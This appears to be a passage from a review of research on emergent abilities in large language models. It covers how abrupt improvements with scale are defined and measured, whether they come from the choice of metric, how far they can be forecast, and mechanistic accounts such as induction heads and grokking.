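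Brown and colleagues also checked whether the model had memorised the answers. They searched the training data for the 2,000 problems, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so the training data may still have contained lessons in addition, but memorised answers are unlikely to account for a score of 80%.

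### Measuring how abrupt a change is

Wei's team judged the shape of each curve by eye. The researchers behind BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many contributors wrote for testing language models, proposed two formulas in 2022 that do this with arithmetic. Both start from the total improvement I, which is the highest score in a family of models minus the lowest. It takes a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Both then look at the steps, the differences in score between each model and the next larger one:

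linearity = I ÷ √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

A single very large step changes a mean a lot but barely changes a median. When one step supplies most of the improvement, linearity is therefore low and breakthroughness is high.

If eight models improved in seven equal steps, linearity and breakthroughness would both be 7. For GPT-3 on three-digit addition with fifty examples, the steps are 0.30, −0.15, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 7.50 and 72.0 percentage points, for a total improvement of 80.25. Linearity is this total divided by the square root of the mean squared step, which is about 27.4, so it comes to about 2.9. Breakthroughness uses the square root of the median squared step instead, which is 0.25, so it comes to 321.

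The score of 321 is imprecise because the median step of 0.25 points represents only five answers out of 2,000. If luck had made that step twice as large, breakthroughness would have been about 160. The formula also uses the order of the models but not the differences in their size, so a thirteenfold increase in parameters counts as one step, just as a doubling does. A high score shows that a few steps brought nearly all the improvement, but not whether the improvement would still look abrupt if researchers trained more models of intermediate sizes.

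### How the list reached 137

Wei and colleagues collected their cases from existing papers and trained no new models. They plotted published scores against training computation and, in an appendix, against the number of parameters. They left out the size of the training data because many developers used the same number of training examples for every model in a family.

Two of the authors sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They acknowledged that the definition was potentially subjective, since people can disagree about what is near random, but thought that any numerical rule would only build the same subjectivity into a formula. They classed 67 tasks (about a third) as emergent, 58 as smoothly improving and 45 as flat, meaning that no model did better than chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because the results were too noisy or got worse with scale.

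The sorting did not reveal what emergent tasks have in common. Tasks about analogies, truthfulness and emotional understanding were among those most often emergent. Relatively few arithmetic and mathematics tasks were, which surprised the researchers because some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic. Performance on BIG-bench's "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, but its "modified arithmetic" was emergent. The researchers found no general explanation for their cases, though they suggested why some thresholds might exist. A problem that takes many steps may require a network with enough layers to perform them, and answering factual questions may require enough parameters to store the facts.

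Wei later published a longer list as a blog post, *137 Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. It consists of the 67 tasks from BIG-bench, 51 topics from MMLU, seven tasks from individual papers and 12 techniques for prompting or training a model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from anatomy to international law.

The number 137 counts benchmark entries rather than distinct abilities. High school microeconomics and macroeconomics are separate entries, and so are three subjects in medicine. A model that became better at multiple-choice exams in general could pass the threshold in dozens of subjects at once. The list gives the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla as the first model to succeed on 44 of the MMLU topics. The next smaller version that Wei's team considered has 7 billion parameters, and the larger one used about 66 times as much training computation.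 These 44 entries are good evidence that performance differs between the two versions, but they provide little evidence about whether it changes suddenly between those sizes.

Many of the BIG-bench entries have a similar weakness. For 25 of the 67, the first model to beat chance was the 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, the largest model in the survey. Only the last point on each of those curves is above chance. One point can't show whether performance would keep rising, and a single high score is more likely to be luck than several would be.

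Wei and colleagues extend the definition to 12 techniques, calling a technique emergent if it brings no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, helped LaMDA with mathematical word problems only at about 68 billion parameters. Training models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" helped those with as few as 40 million parameters add eight-digit numbers. The models on the list range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, a factor of more than 13,000, so there is no single size threshold for emergence.

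One entry is a good reason to keep the definition anyway. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and Brown's team suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. They recommended training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the usual one-directional design, and its 540-billion-parameter version did better than chance, so GPT-3's flat curve was not evidence that this type of model could never do the task. The definition is useful as a reminder that larger models may succeed where smaller ones have repeatedly failed.

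### Small models with listed abilities

If only larger models can have an emergent ability, a smaller model that has it looks like a counterexample. Wei and colleagues reported several such cases themselves. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near random, while PaLM with 62 billion did not. PaLM was trained on more code and more text in languages other than English than LaMDA was, and it processed numbers digit by digit. Nobody had tested which of these differences mattered, because training the necessary models would have cost too much.

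Techniques can also seem to need a large model and then turn out to work in a smaller one. In one case, the apparent threshold fell by a factor of more than fifty within a few months. An early study found that fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at 68 billion. Soon afterwards, other researchers obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that people rated above much larger ones on a broad range of uses.

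The prompt can also affect whether an ability seems to emerge. In BIG-bench's "cycled letters" task, where a model must restore a word whose letters have been rotated, no model in the survey did better than random. But when Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a task of this kind with 100 examples in the prompt, it restored 37.9% of the words, and the score rose fairly smoothly with size, from 4.6% for the smallest model. The BIG-bench results that Wei's team plotted used only two examples. The two versions of the task may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a short prompt can produce a flat curve.

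Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence that training can replace size. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes Calculon, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic with each number split into digits. It reached high accuracy on four-digit and five-digit problems, on which the much larger GPT-3 had done poorly. When the researchers showed GPT-3 the same way of splitting numbers through examples in the prompt, it did worse than in the original GPT-3 paper. Calculon shows that a network of GPT-2's size can carry out the calculation, but it is not a strict counterexample, because it was trained for the task and Wei's few-shot tests allow no such training.

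That qualification does not apply to newer models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested several models that had been pre-trained but not fine-tuned on instructions or arithmetic. On simple addition problems, three models from 2024 scored almost perfectly. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 100%, OLMo 2 with 7 billion scored 99%, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion scored 98.5%. GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters had scored 0.9% on its three-digit problems. The tests were not identical, so the exact difference means little, but models of about this size had clearly gone from failing at simple sums to almost always getting them right.

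Wei's team wrote that the scale at which an ability emerges is "not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data, architectures or training might make it available to smaller models. A small model from 2024 that can do three-digit addition therefore does not refute their report about GPT-3. It does show that the short definition, "not present in smaller models", is incomplete, because it is false of three-digit addition if it refers to all smaller models. It can be true only within a particular family of models that share a design and a training procedure, and only for a particular prompt and test.

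With those details filled in, the definition is easy to apply, but the same ability can count as emergent in one model family and not in another. In GPT-3, addition appeared between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. In *Modular Arithmetic*, the versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters both scored 100%, so a researcher who compared only those two would find no emergence. If addition has a threshold in that family, it is below 8 billion parameters, and finding it would require training and testing smaller models in the same way.

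## Whether the jump depends on the metric, and whether it can be forecast

The scale at which an ability seems to emerge depends on the model family and the prompt, and may also depend on how researchers score the answers. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that a metric can make steady improvement look like a jump, and that this explains at least some of the emergent abilities Wei's team had listed.

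Schaeffer's team defines emergent abilities as "sharp and unpredictable changes in model outputs" as models grow. A change is sharp if the ability goes from absent to present seemingly at once, and unpredictable if nobody could foresee the scale at which it does so. This definition combines a sentence by Wei's team with one by Ganguli's. It is narrower than the first sentence of Wei's definition, which requires only that small models lack the ability and larger ones have it. An ability that arrived gradually and at a predictable scale would be emergent by that sentence but not by Schaeffer's definition. Some later writers combine the two definitions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives Wei's definition but adds that the capabilities "appear suddenly", and notes that Schaeffer's team contested the suddenness.

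### How exact match can produce a jump

The argument starts from the loss, which usually falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose that a model with N parameters has an average loss per token of

loss(N) = (c/N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability that the model gives to the right token is

p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^a),

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the right answer has five tokens, and that the model's chance of getting one of them right does not depend on whether it gets the others right. Then

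exact match ≈ p⁵

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ 5(1 − p).

| Probability of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 |

Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one mistake per answer on average and raises exact match by 14 percentage points, while raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 removes one more mistake but raises exact match by 42 points. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With twenty tokens, a model with p = 0.7 would almost never get a whole answer right, and one with p = 0.9 would do so only 12% of the time.

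A short test can hide the early part of the curve. If p is 0.3, the model gets about one five-token answer in 400 exactly right. On a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero, and the researcher may conclude it can't do the task at all. If she has also tested only a few large models, the curve will seem to jump from zero to a high score.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model that fails to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong for the same reason. If the digits in each answer were always all right or all wrong, a model with p = 0.9 would get 90% of its answers exactly right instead of 59%, and exact match would rise as smoothly as p. The formula therefore shows how a metric could produce a jump, but finding out whether it did requires testing real models.

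### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer's team began with arithmetic in GPT-3 because earlier papers had featured it prominently. They tested four versions of the model, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. Performance jumped under exact match when the answer had four or five digits, but it improved steadily when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct the answer. They then generated more test questions and found that all four models did better than chance, and that exact match fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

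This is good evidence that the smaller versions of GPT-3 had some of the ability before it showed up in exact-match scores. The evidence for smoothness is weaker, because the study had no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. Schaeffer's team also did not set aside the largest model's results and try to forecast them. They predicted that the curve would be smooth, which is easier than predicting its values.

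They next applied BIG-bench's breakthroughness formula to the benchmark's published results. Across every available combination of task, metric and model family, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. The cases that Wei had labelled emergent by hand used only 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of those cases used either exact match or multiple-choice grade. Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), gives 29 metrics instead of the paper's 39.

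Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. If a question has two options and the probability the model assigns to the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between that probability and 1, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer's team used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared.

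These results support the argument, but the number of metrics is weaker evidence than it seems. The 39 metrics include several measures of gender bias, which don't measure ability, and the count does not show how many tasks each metric covered. BIG-bench often scores one task with several metrics, which helps the argument. The explanation is also less complete for multiple-choice questions than for long answers. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so crossing the halfway mark on one question hardly moves it. The average jumps only if the model crosses that mark on many questions at about the same model size, and the metric does not explain why that would happen.

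Some of the listed jumps may be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They estimate around a million combinations, although multiplying their figures gives 88,000. Either number is large enough for a few curves to look abrupt by chance.

For the last test, they deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a cutoff they chose, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying every image in a series correctly. These experiments show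 that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but they don't show that it produced the jumps in language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities. They claim only that some of the reported ones seem to be mirages. In a rival theory by Caballero and colleagues, the scaling law itself changes slope at certain points. Schaeffer's team accepts that this theory may be right about some abilities and their own about others.

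### Wei's replies

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei answered that exact match is often the metric people care about. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants exactly 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit tells us little about whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding that credit would be arbitrary.

Wei is right about what users want, but this does not answer Schaeffer's claim about the cause of the jump. A key with only four of its five notches cut correctly won't open the lock. Cutting the fifth makes the key useful all at once, even if the locksmith worked at a steady pace. Wei is interested mainly in the usefulness, and Schaeffer in the process that produces it.

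Wei challenges Schaeffer more directly with a BIG-bench task that uses the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss itself has a large kink where the models suddenly improve, and performance still rises sharply at the same size under several metrics that give partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) later found similar cases in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Neither curve became smooth, so a continuous metric removes only some jumps.

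Critics also told Wei that any curve would look smooth if enough models were plotted. Nobody expects one extra parameter to raise a 1,000,000-parameter model's score from 50% to 90%. Wei agreed that this was reasonable in theory but said the smoothness would change little, because a forecaster who has seen only the flat part of a curve still can't predict the rise.

In his most constructive reply, he wrote that a smooth substitute for exact match would be very significant if it let researchers predict the exact-match score. His own team had found early improvements in loss in 2022, but could not use them to forecast when the scores would rise. He suggested that researchers try forecasting a large model's loss from small models and then converting the forecast into an exact-match score, though in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that this would work.

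### Forecasts from smaller models

There was already one striking forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which came out a month before Schaeffer's paper, describes how the company predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The smaller models behind the forecast had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. OpenAI fitted the formula

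−(average of log pass rate) = a × C^(−k),

where C is the training computation, a and k are positive constants, and the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Schaeffer's derivation leads to nearly the same formula. If exact match is p⁵, its negative logarithm is five times the loss per token, so it falls as a power law whenever the loss does. Logarithms also make very small improvements visible, because a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 counts for as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

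OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate, and describes the other forecasts as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

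The forecast extrapolated a long way, but only for problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI set this restriction because it could not estimate extremely low pass rates. It therefore had no forecast for the problems that small models never solve, which matter most in a dispute about emergence.

OpenAI also wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking based on its odds, not its outcome. Performance had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Wei cites this reversal as a great example of emergence and doubts that another metric would make it look predictable.

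In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast the exact score instead of replacing it with another metric. They objected to substitute metrics for much the same reason as Wei, and blamed the flat part of the curve on tests too coarse to detect rare successes. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same problem up to about 100,000 times, stopping after one or two successes. If the first success comes on attempt 4,000, the estimated pass rate is 1 in 4,000.

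"Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation" used models with 0.03 billion to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. It predicted a HumanEval score of 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%. The abstract highlights this relative error of 0.05%, but the other forecasts were less exact. With a second set of models, the HumanEval forecast was about 3% too high, and the forecast for a task that asks which film a row of emoji describes was 19% too high. For the hardest problems, the paper also used the loss on the right answer, so a smooth substitute for the exact score did help to predict it, as Wei had asked.

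However, the forecast was for a model with only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. It used about 2.6 times the computation, since the amount of training text grew in proportion. The model was still bad at the tasks. It named the right film about once in 400 attempts, so Hu's team had predicted a small improvement within the flat part of the curve, not the rise that people call emergence. PassUntil also does not yet work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect.

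Hu and colleagues tested models on eight BIG-bench tasks with deliberately strange patterns. On five, performance improved faster than their scaling law allows. They could fit a curve to these results afterwards but did not claim to predict them. The other three tasks were so hard that the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts.

### Forecasts from chance level

Predicting an ability is harder when every available model still performs at chance, and Snell and colleagues addressed this problem. They found that performance began to rise in weaker models when they fine-tuned on a task than when they put a few examples in the prompt, and that with more fine-tuning data it began to rise in still weaker models. So they fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, measured where the rise began each time, and extrapolated to estimate where it would begin with only the few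 examples that a prompt contains.

They fitted the method to partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters and checked it on versions with 7 and 13 billion. The table shows how much more computation it took to train the first model that succeeded than to train the strongest model used in the earliest successful forecast.

| Benchmark | Subject | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
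| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Snell's team counted a forecast as successful if it placed the start of the rise within 0.1 of the right pre-training loss. That margin may be generous. They also made a forecast for LLaMA 2, Meta's model family, on a difficult programming benchmark that its 70-billion-parameter version almost always failed. They expected the rise to begin at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take a model with around 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss would mean a nearly threefold error in model size. Many of their forecasts were much closer than 0.1, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this one against.

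They acknowledge that a factor of four falls far short of the factor of 1,000 in the GPT-4 report, and that high-stakes decisions may need longer-range forecasts. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because OpenAI's smaller models could already solve the problems used in its forecast.

More recent work has improved forecasts for ordinary benchmarks. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave a model the text of a good solution and measured how well it predicted each token, weighting some tokens more than others. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps of a solution it is given. The researchers built 80 such measures and used whichever had extrapolated best on the early part of training.

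They tested this on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used the first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of computation. Their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, so its lower average error comes mainly from avoiding large misses.

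This nearly meets Wei's condition, since a smooth measure predicted ordinary accuracy over a considerable distance. But Patel and colleagues made their predictions within one training run and have not shown that the method can predict the accuracy of large models from small ones. On hard reasoning benchmarks, they extrapolated their own measures over about a fourfold increase in computation but did not convert the results into forecasts of accuracy.

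Forecasting a task score remains much less reliable than forecasting the loss. Patel's team cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues that found that only a minority of task-specific scaling laws extrapolate reliably. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also describes such laws as noisier and less reliable. It estimates the upper range of scores that models reach with a given amount of computation, rather than forecasting a single score.

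### Variation between training runs

A single score may be the wrong thing to forecast if two runs of the same training procedure can end differently. Every run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the network's initial weights and usually the order of its training data. Published scaling curves usually show one run for each model size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds. In one experiment, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between. When the team plotted performance on a counting task against network size for each seed, some curves were abrupt and others nearly straight, although the data and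 training settings were the same.

Suppose that 30% of training runs learn a task at one model size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the small model fail and the large one succeed, which looks like emergence. She has a 42% chance of seeing no difference and a 9% chance of seeing the large model do worse. She could not tell from one pair of models that the probability of success had risen only from 30% to 70%.

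In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain network size, while the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. Zhao and colleagues argue, against Wei, that the size at which one run jumps need not be the size at which the task becomes learnable, since some smaller networks had already learned it. They also challenge Schaeffer by showing that the runs still split into successes and failures when exact match is replaced with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

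The share of successful runs also still changed somewhat abruptly with size. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers, but at three layers a group of runs did very well. Zhao's team interprets three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only at much larger sizes, so a single run per size would probably have missed this threshold.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the team reset part of a finished model to random values and trained it further. They did this with two Qwen2.5 models, using news articles mixed with MMLU questions and 80 different resets for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the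 other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better. The split also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single group.

This experiment is suggestive, but its 80 runs shared most of their starting weights, and the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned a format. Models trained separately from the start give its conclusion some support. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares Pythia models of several sizes, where models of the same size differ only in their seeds. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned a simple repetition task, but some smaller models never did. Larger models tended to learn it earlier, although the timing varied even among models of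 the same size.

If chance decides which runs succeed, a forecaster can give only a probability before training starts, but may be able to do better during training. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their seeds. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, each learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in its input. Earlier research had found that a component that attends to the previous token forms before this ability. Howe used that component as a warning sign, and it appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training up to that point. A drop in the training loss ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps before the ability.

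Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 10 out of 10 runs of a wider network and 9 out of 10 on a different artificial language. But when he changed the learning rate or the number of examples per training step, the gap between warning and ability could more than double, so the fixed window would have failed. He also built a language in which the component is useful for another purpose. When he blocked the ability there, the warning sign still appeared in all ten runs. Combining the sign with a change in the network's behaviour removed these false alarms. The method depends on knowing which ability to look for and which component precedes it, and for most abilities of large models nobody knows which component that is.

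### What the metric argument refutes

Schaeffer's team showed that a jump in exact match doesn't imply an equally abrupt change in the model. A steadily improving model can produce the same jump, so calling the change a phase transition requires other evidence, such as a kink in the loss or a split between training runs. Researchers have found such evidence for some tasks.

The first sentence of Wei's definition still holds if "not present" means too unreliable to use. In the five-token example, a smaller model that gets 3% of its answers right and a larger one that gets 86% right lie on the same smooth curve, but only the larger one is reliable enough to use for arithmetic.

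Wei's claim about prediction also holds, in a narrower form. Smooth improvement makes a forecast possible in principle, but researchers still have to measure it before the ordinary score changes and work out how the two are related. OpenAI did this across a factor of 1,000 for problems that its small models could sometimes solve, whereas Snell's team, working from models that scored at chance, managed a factor of four at most. The researchers also chose the task for each of these forecasts. Wei points out that nobody has tested models on every possible task, so nobody knows all the abilities they already have, and a better metric can't help forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

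## Definitions by loss, by training step and by formula

Wei and colleagues compared models by size, which is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters could beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on the MMLU exam, and attribute this to more and better-filtered training text. Some researchers have therefore kept the idea of a threshold but looked for it in the pre-training loss or the number of training steps. Others have tried to write the definition as a formula.

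### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues call an ability emergent when models with a low enough pre-training loss have it and models with a higher loss do not. Since the loss depends on both model size and length of training, a small model that has trained for a long time can have a lower loss than a large one that has barely started.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" tests whether models with the same loss have the same abilities. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. The scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but on most tasks they did not line up when plotted against computation. The researchers also trained smaller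 models from scratch in 28 runs, and the scores of these models mostly followed a common curve when plotted against loss.

On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The four were MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K, a Chinese exam called C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du's team found it surprising that such different tests had the same threshold, though it is a little less surprising because the four cover only two kinds of task. The evidence for the threshold comes mainly from three models, because the smaller ones stayed close to guessing on all four tests and the published results for other model families were inconclusive.

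The paper also states the definition as a formula:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise.

L is the pre-training loss, η (eta) is the threshold, 0 stands for the score expected from guessing, and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. The formula does not require a jump at η, because f may start near zero, and in the experiment the scores climbed gradually after the threshold. An ability whose curve only bends can therefore be emergent in this sense, but it would not meet Schaeffer's requirement of a sharp change.

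Du and colleagues use a scaling law to recover Wei's threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training text, a model with N parameters has a loss of

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. The loss reaches η when

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Larger models have the ability and smaller ones do not, as in Wei's definition. The equation applies to a fixed amount of training text, but a smaller model can reach the same loss if it is trained on more. This is one reason the size at which an ability appears differs between model families.

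To check whether the threshold depended on the metric, Du's team also rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. The curves still bent at the threshold. The Brier score had improved somewhat before that point, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. If a model puts all its probability on option A for every four-option question, its average Brier score, summed over the options, is 1.5. If it always gives each option 25%, its score falls to 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better, but it has still learned nothing about the questions. They suspect that the smooth curves in Schaeffer's paper have the same problem. They calculate that only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks shown there, though they had to assume how Schaeffer's team had scaled the Brier score.

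The definition's main weakness is that losses are hard to compare. A model's loss depends on the text it is tested on and on how its developers divide text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in this experiment may correspond to a different number elsewhere. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on one public collection of text and correcting for vocabulary size. Even then, models with the same loss may differ in ability. Berti and colleagues note that the link between loss and ability can disappear when the test material differs from the training material.

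### Changes during a single training run

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) count new capabilities as emergent whether they come from more parameters, more training data or more training steps. On this view, researchers can study emergence by comparing a model with earlier versions of itself.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 Transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention head is a component of a Transformer that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the token before it. The induction head can then locate the token that followed "cat"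 earlier and raise the probability of "sat". This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

They measured in-context learning by how much the earlier text helps a model predict later text:

in-context learning score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token.

If a model's average loss is 3.2 on the 50th token and 2.8 on the 500th, its in-context learning score is 2.8 − 3.2 = −0.4. A lower score means more in-context learning. Researchers measure few-shot learning differently, by success at a particular task.

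Early in training, this score improved sharply over a short period in every model with more than one layer. During the same period, induction heads formed and the models gained most of their in-context learning ability. The change also appeared as a bump in the training loss, so it did not depend on an all-or-nothing metric.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement or only formed at the same time, the researchers changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads could form. The improvement shifted with them. When they switched off the heads in small models, in-context learning fell greatly. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they rated that evidence as medium. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a test on larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters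 predicted the next token in artificial sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is strong evidence that induction heads matter for these sequences, but it does not show that they account for most in-context learning in ordinary text.

Someone who compared only the finished models would find induction heads in nearly all of them and, by Wei's definition, might see no emergence except between one-layer and two-layer models. The timing may also be predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified Transformer, the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length makes it about four times as long.

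Nanda and colleagues studied grokking, another change during training. They trained small Transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In grokking, a network soon fits its training examples but keeps failing on new ones. After a long plateau, its loss on new examples drops sharply.

The researchers worked out the method the networks had learned. The networks represent each number as an angle and add two numbers by combining rotations, using identities such as

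cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

Once Nanda and colleagues had identified this mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. They found that the networks first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general mechanism, and finally removed the memorised answers. They conclude that grokking is not a sudden shift, even though the networks' performance on new examples changes abruptly.

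*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes Varma and colleagues' later explanation of grokking. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty for large weights. The general mechanism eventually replaces memorisation because it is more efficient, meaning it can produce its answers with smaller weights. The review also notes that researchers usually derive such measures of progress from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages. The measures can therefore show afterwards that an ability was developing, but nobody could have used them to predict grokking in the first network where it happened.

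A smooth loss curve may also hide a change. In the unreviewed preprint *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss curves showed no transition, but statistics about the model's words changed at a distinct point, when it began to produce real words instead of fragments. They treat these statistics as continuous measures, but a count of correct words gives credit only when every letter is right, so steady improvement at predicting letters could produce some of the same effect.

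### Percolation and a definition with three conditions

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, claim that earlier work on neural networks had never defined emergence. They object that researchers had used the word for sudden improvements with quite different causes. Their own definition has three conditions for an ability to emerge as data, computation or size increases:

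- performance improves nonlinearly on a task that needs the ability;
- several tasks show such an improvement at the same time;
- the model learns a structure behind its data that helps it acquire the ability, and progress on the ability tracks the learning of that structure.

Grammar is one such structure, because a model that learns it should improve at every task that requires well-formed sentences. The researchers borrowed the idea from physics, where several properties of a material change together when a liquid's particles form a crystal. They present this as one possible definition and say it is not meant to cover the use of "emergent" for abilities that arise without explicit supervision.

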